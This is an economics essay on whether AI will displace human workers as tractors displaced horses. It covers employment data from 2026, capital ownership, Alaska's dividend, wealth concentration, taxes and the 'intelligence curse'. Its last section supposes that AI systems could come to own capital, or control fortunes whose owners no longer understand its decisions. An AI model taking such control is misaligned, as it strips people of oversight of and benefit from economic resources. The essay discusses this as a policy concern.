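Garicano's example is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and within a year AI models beat radiologists on some benchmarks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that more than 500 AI imaging products have been cleared for use in the United States. Yet hospitals are short of radiologists, and Garicano reports that their wages are at record highs. He argues that legal liability and the variety of real cases keep a person involved in every scan. An aging population has also increased the demand for scans, so AI may have contributed little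 to the demand for radiologists. The example also comes from a period when AI needs supervision, and it is little evidence of how long that period will last.

In Garicano's model, the "low-skilled" workers at risk are all those who know less than the AI, a group that grows as AI improves. Even if one condition fails, workers are not guaranteed a living wage.

### Employment in 2026

So far there is no sign of a general collapse in demand for human work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month in records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, which probably overstates growth.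 These figures are reassuring about the present, but demand for horses also looked healthy before 1915, so they are weak evidence about what comes next.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace, up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms made these cuts mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than firing them, and base pay has not adjusted much. This somewhat resembles how farmers stopped raising colts but kept their grown horses, though a firm can resume hiring much faster than a breeder can rebuild a herd.

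The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, warns against reading too much into this kind of distinction, because automation can make a product so cheap that the extra sales require more workers. Canals increased demand for horses in this way, but the same has not yet happened for young workers in the most automated occupations.

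AI may not be the cause of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as descriptive and say that some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment growth differs by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The difference shrinks to 9 points after they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, and to 8 points after they also account for interest rates and remote work. With all three controls, they can no longer rule out that the difference is zero. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

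Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6 percent early in the year and thinks AI may be part of the reason. Johnston and Makridis, whose results appear in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*, compared local industries with the same industries in other states. Where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7 percent higher and employment about 4 percent higher. Both findings can be right, since an industry that grows because of AI can employ more people overall while hiring fewer graduates.

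## Owning capital and voting: income that does not depend on wages

The previous objections are all reasons to think that human work will keep some value. The objection from ownership and politics is that people would not share the horse's fate even if their work lost all its value. A working horse lived on what its labor was worth to its owner, but people can also live on dividends, rent or a pension, as many retired people already do.

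Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that people can own capital, and that every share in a company ultimately belongs to someone, directly or through something like a retirement fund. If too few people own capital, the rest can vote to share the returns, and if the government ignores them, they can revolt. Each of these three steps is a fallback for the one before, so the objection fails completely only if all three fail.

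### Alaska's dividend

Their example of the second step is Alaska, which saves part of its oil revenue in a Permanent Fund and pays most residents a yearly dividend. Voters approved the constitutional amendment behind the fund by two to one. The dividend was $1,884 in 2014. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists the latest dividend as $1,200, including $200 for energy costs. The other $1,000 is the same as in 2025, which Sabbatini (2026), in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, describes as the lowest dividend after inflation since payments began in 1982.

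The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) values the fund at $86.3 billion, or roughly $140,000 for each of the 600,000 or so people who receive the dividend. But the fund also pays for more than half of state operations in an ordinary year, according to the Juneau Independent, so the dividend competes with public services. A formula set the dividend until 2016, when the state was short of money, and lawmakers have set it since. Since 2020, they have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years.

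Alaska therefore gives the argument some support. Voters approved the fund, and politicians still seem to fear cutting the dividend before an election, but the dividend has shrunk anyway. It was also never enough to live on. If the fund earned 4 percent and paid out all of it, each recipient would get less than $6,000 a year.

### How much capital would replace a wage?

At a 4 percent return, replacing a $60,000 wage takes $1.5 million of capital. Few families have that much. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) reports that a household with $1 million in stocks is already wealthier than about four in five American families.

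The country as a whole is much closer to having enough. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, gives Federal Reserve figures for the wealth of the richest households in the second quarter of 2026. Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, adds that the top 1 percent's share is the highest since the records began in 1989, and that the bottom half of households holds 2.3 percent. These figures imply the following averages:

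| Households | Average wealth | Yearly income at 4% | Yearly income at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $63,000 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| All households | $1.36 million | $54,000 | $272,000 |
| Top 1%, except the top 0.1% | $26 million | $1.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Top 0.1% | $204 million | $8.2 million | $41 million |

Even at today's rates, the returns on an equal share of all household wealth would almost replace one $60,000 wage. The returns on the bottom half's actual wealth would replace about two weeks of that wage. The last column shows what might happen if automation made capital much more productive, but it overstates how well the bottom half would do, because much of their wealth is in the homes they live in.

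Shares are a better guide to who would gain from AI, and fewer people own them. The bottom half holds 1.1 percent of stocks and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), and the richest 1 percent own more than half of stock wealth, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). In 2025, 19 percent of families owned stocks directly, and Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*, puts their typical holding at $30,000. At 4 percent that yields $1,200 a year, the same as Alaska's dividend. (Many more families own stocks through retirement accounts.)

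None of this shows who owns the AI companies. The economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that the Federal Reserve's data assume every group holds the same mix of stocks. The figures are also partly projections because the underlying household survey takes place only every three years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*.

Growth could make sharing much easier. Suppose output per person grows tenfold, from $90,000 today to $900,000. An equal dividend of 10 percent of output would then pay everyone $90,000, as much as the economy now produces per person. The other 90 percent could go to the owners of capital. People could lose their wages entirely and still be better off than most are today, unless land or energy had become far more expensive.

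A rich enough economy could support everyone at modest cost to the owners of capital. Whether most people would get the money through their own investments depends on how concentrated ownership becomes.

### Would capital income concentrate?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next unless something like a war or heavy taxation interrupts this, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, accumulation corrected itself because the return on each unit of capital fell and wages rose as the rich accumulated more. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to a worker with two hands. If robots can swing the hammers, this correction stops because more capital no longer needs more workers.

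An example with two invented families shows how the gap could then grow. Both earn 10 percent a year on their capital and have no other income. One has $10 million and reinvests half of its return, so its wealth grows by 5 percent a year. The other has $1 million and reinvests a fifth, so its wealth grows by 2 percent. After 50 years, the first has about $115 million and the second $2.7 million, which means the first has gone from 10 times as rich as the second to more than 40 times as rich. The second family's children could work their way up in an economy with wages, but after full automation they would have only what they inherited.

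Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. They put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for public stocks. If all income came from capital and every asset earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth. They expect the income Gini to go higher, perhaps to 0.95, because a cheap house gains little from automation while companies gain a lot. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Fast-growing firms are also often private, which shuts out ordinary savers. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

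In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies that Trammell and Patel go straight to an extreme case in which labor's share of income is zero. He sees only two ways this could happen. Machines could be perfect substitutes for people, which he finds implausible, or capital could keep growing faster than labor forever. The second requires new machines to remain worth buying no matter how many already exist.

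That condition is hard to meet because AI hardware goes out of date quickly. Suppose a $100,000 machine loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a return of 3 percent. The machine must earn $33,000 a year, or nobody will buy it. Once there are so many machines that another would earn less, investors only replace old ones. Labor's share then stops falling, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 percent of income. Faster progress makes machines better at replacing workers but also makes them obsolete sooner.

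Both sides accept that AI hardware depreciates quickly, and Trammell and Patel cite an estimate of 30 percent a year for AI chips. The two sides disagree about what happens to returns as machines multiply. Trammell and Patel assume that robots can build more robots for a very long time before land or materials run short. Albrecht expects returns to fall below the required level because something runs short or customers grow less interested in more of the same goods. Restrepo's result, that nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, needs an assumption like Trammell and Patel's.

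Albrecht is right that machines becoming good substitutes for workers is not enough to imply a labor share of zero. But he mostly measures inequality by the split between capital and labor, and says little about who owns the capital. If capital received 80 percent of income and half of households owned 1 percent of the stocks, most people would still depend on a small and shrinking part of the economy.

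### What the labor share shows

Evidence from the labor share is largely inconclusive so far. In their essay, revised in January 2026, Trammell and Patel report that capital's share had recently risen to as much as 44 percent in the US nonfarm business sector, leaving about 56 percent for labor. This is unusually high, since capital's share in rich countries has historically moved between 20 and 40 percent. They also note that capital's share is lower and has risen less in the US economy as a whole.

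One would expect the labor share to fall if machines were replacing workers, but also if spending shifted toward industries that use a lot of equipment, or if companies gained the power to charge higher prices. The treatment of housing and depreciation can also change the trend. A falling labor share does not show which of these causes is responsible or whether workers are getting poorer, since wages can rise while their share falls.

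### Who would pay for a dividend?

To stop wealth concentrating, Trammell and Patel want a high and progressive tax on capital, preferably a worldwide one. Without a worldwide tax, they expect owners to move their money to countries with lower taxes, which fast growth would make easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. The investor would have twice as much there as in the other after around a decade at a 5 percent return, but in less than a year at a 100 percent return.

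Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax would hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on 5 percent after tax and the government takes half of all returns. Then only machines that earn at least 10 percent before tax are worth building. Companies build fewer machines, so each worker has less equipment and wages fall. Savers can escape the tax in any country by spending their money instead of investing it.

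This objection is serious while most people live on wages, but it weakens as labor's share of income falls. When wages are 60 percent of national income, a tax that cuts them by a tenth costs workers 6 percent of national income. When wages are 5 percent, the same cut costs workers 0.5 percent of national income, and a dividend paid out of the tax could easily make up for it. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, but think it would be worth it to anyone who wants to limit inequality.

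In January 2026 they added a milder option, a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone. This does not penalize saving, because the rate is the same whether people spend now or later. Albrecht, too, mentions consumption and land as things a government could tax in their scenario. If people consumed half of the economy's output, a 20 percent consumption tax would pay for the 10 percent dividend described above. Taxing natural resources alone would probably not raise enough, since Trammell and Patel estimate that these resources earn only about 5 percent of income worldwide. However, a flat tax would not stop ownership from becoming more concentrated.

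They also suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a "baby bonus" for every child. The essay presents both proposals as ideas rather than draft laws.

A national dividend would also leave out most of the world. Citizens of a country with few AI companies cannot vote for a share of profits earned elsewhere. Poor countries have often caught up with rich ones by putting cheap labor to better use, and Trammell and Patel expect this to end once machines can do the work.

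### Would governments still listen?

Voting might lose its influence as labor loses its value. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful organizations look after people because people produce taxes and profits and can threaten their rulers' hold on power, by voting or otherwise. A government that depends on its citizens' work has reason to build schools and protect property. If AI companies provided most of its revenue, it would no longer have that reason.

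The "intelligence curse" is named after the "resource curse," the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse, because oil states still need people to run the wells and staff the army, and their governments know that the oil may run out. Drago and Laine also argue that customers' preference for human workers may not protect those workers' jobs. Parents may well want a human teacher, but the state may stop paying for the school if it gains nothing from educating children.

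Their own examples show that the curse is not inevitable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell much more slowly, from 263 to 109. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, about twice as much as Alaska's holds per recipient.

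Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to its institutions, since it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, if they set up a way to share AI income before their governments stop needing workers, but less encouraging for other countries.

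Pensioners are another counterexample, because most of them do not work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But their pensions depend on the support of younger workers who expect to retire, so this is weaker evidence about a country where hardly anyone works.

Trammell and Patel argue that while democracy lasts, redistribution should become easier. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard, but after full automation that incentive would no longer be needed. Trammell and Patel also doubt that political power has to come from being useful. It can come from being able to do damage, and AI may spread that ability widely. They compare power to exercise, which people once got from physical work and now get at the gym.

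This is the weakest part of their case. One commenter replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a government run by machines, and that the state would have a reason to tighten its control over a population able to use them. The same problem affects Brynjolfsson and McAfee's last step, revolt. Drago and Laine attribute much of Oman's generosity to the threat of revolt, but expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make such threats far less credible. Workers whom nobody needs cannot do much harm by going on strike, either, so the same loss of demand for labor that lowered wages could also weaken votes and revolts.

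### If AI systems own the capital

All three steps assume that the owners of capital are human. Smith has raised the possibility that AI systems could come to own themselves. The income from their work might then not go to any person, just as none of the income from tractors went to the horses they replaced.

The same reader of Trammell and Patel's essay thinks humanity's share of capital could fall to roughly zero even if people start out owning everything. Fast change creates new kinds of assets, and AI systems would know better than people which ones to buy. Even an investor who held a bit of everything might miss the new assets.

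The law does not now let software hold property in its own name, and a legislature could keep it that way. But an AI that managed a fortune for owners who no longer understood its decisions might control the money without owning it, and a ban on AI ownership would do little to prevent that.
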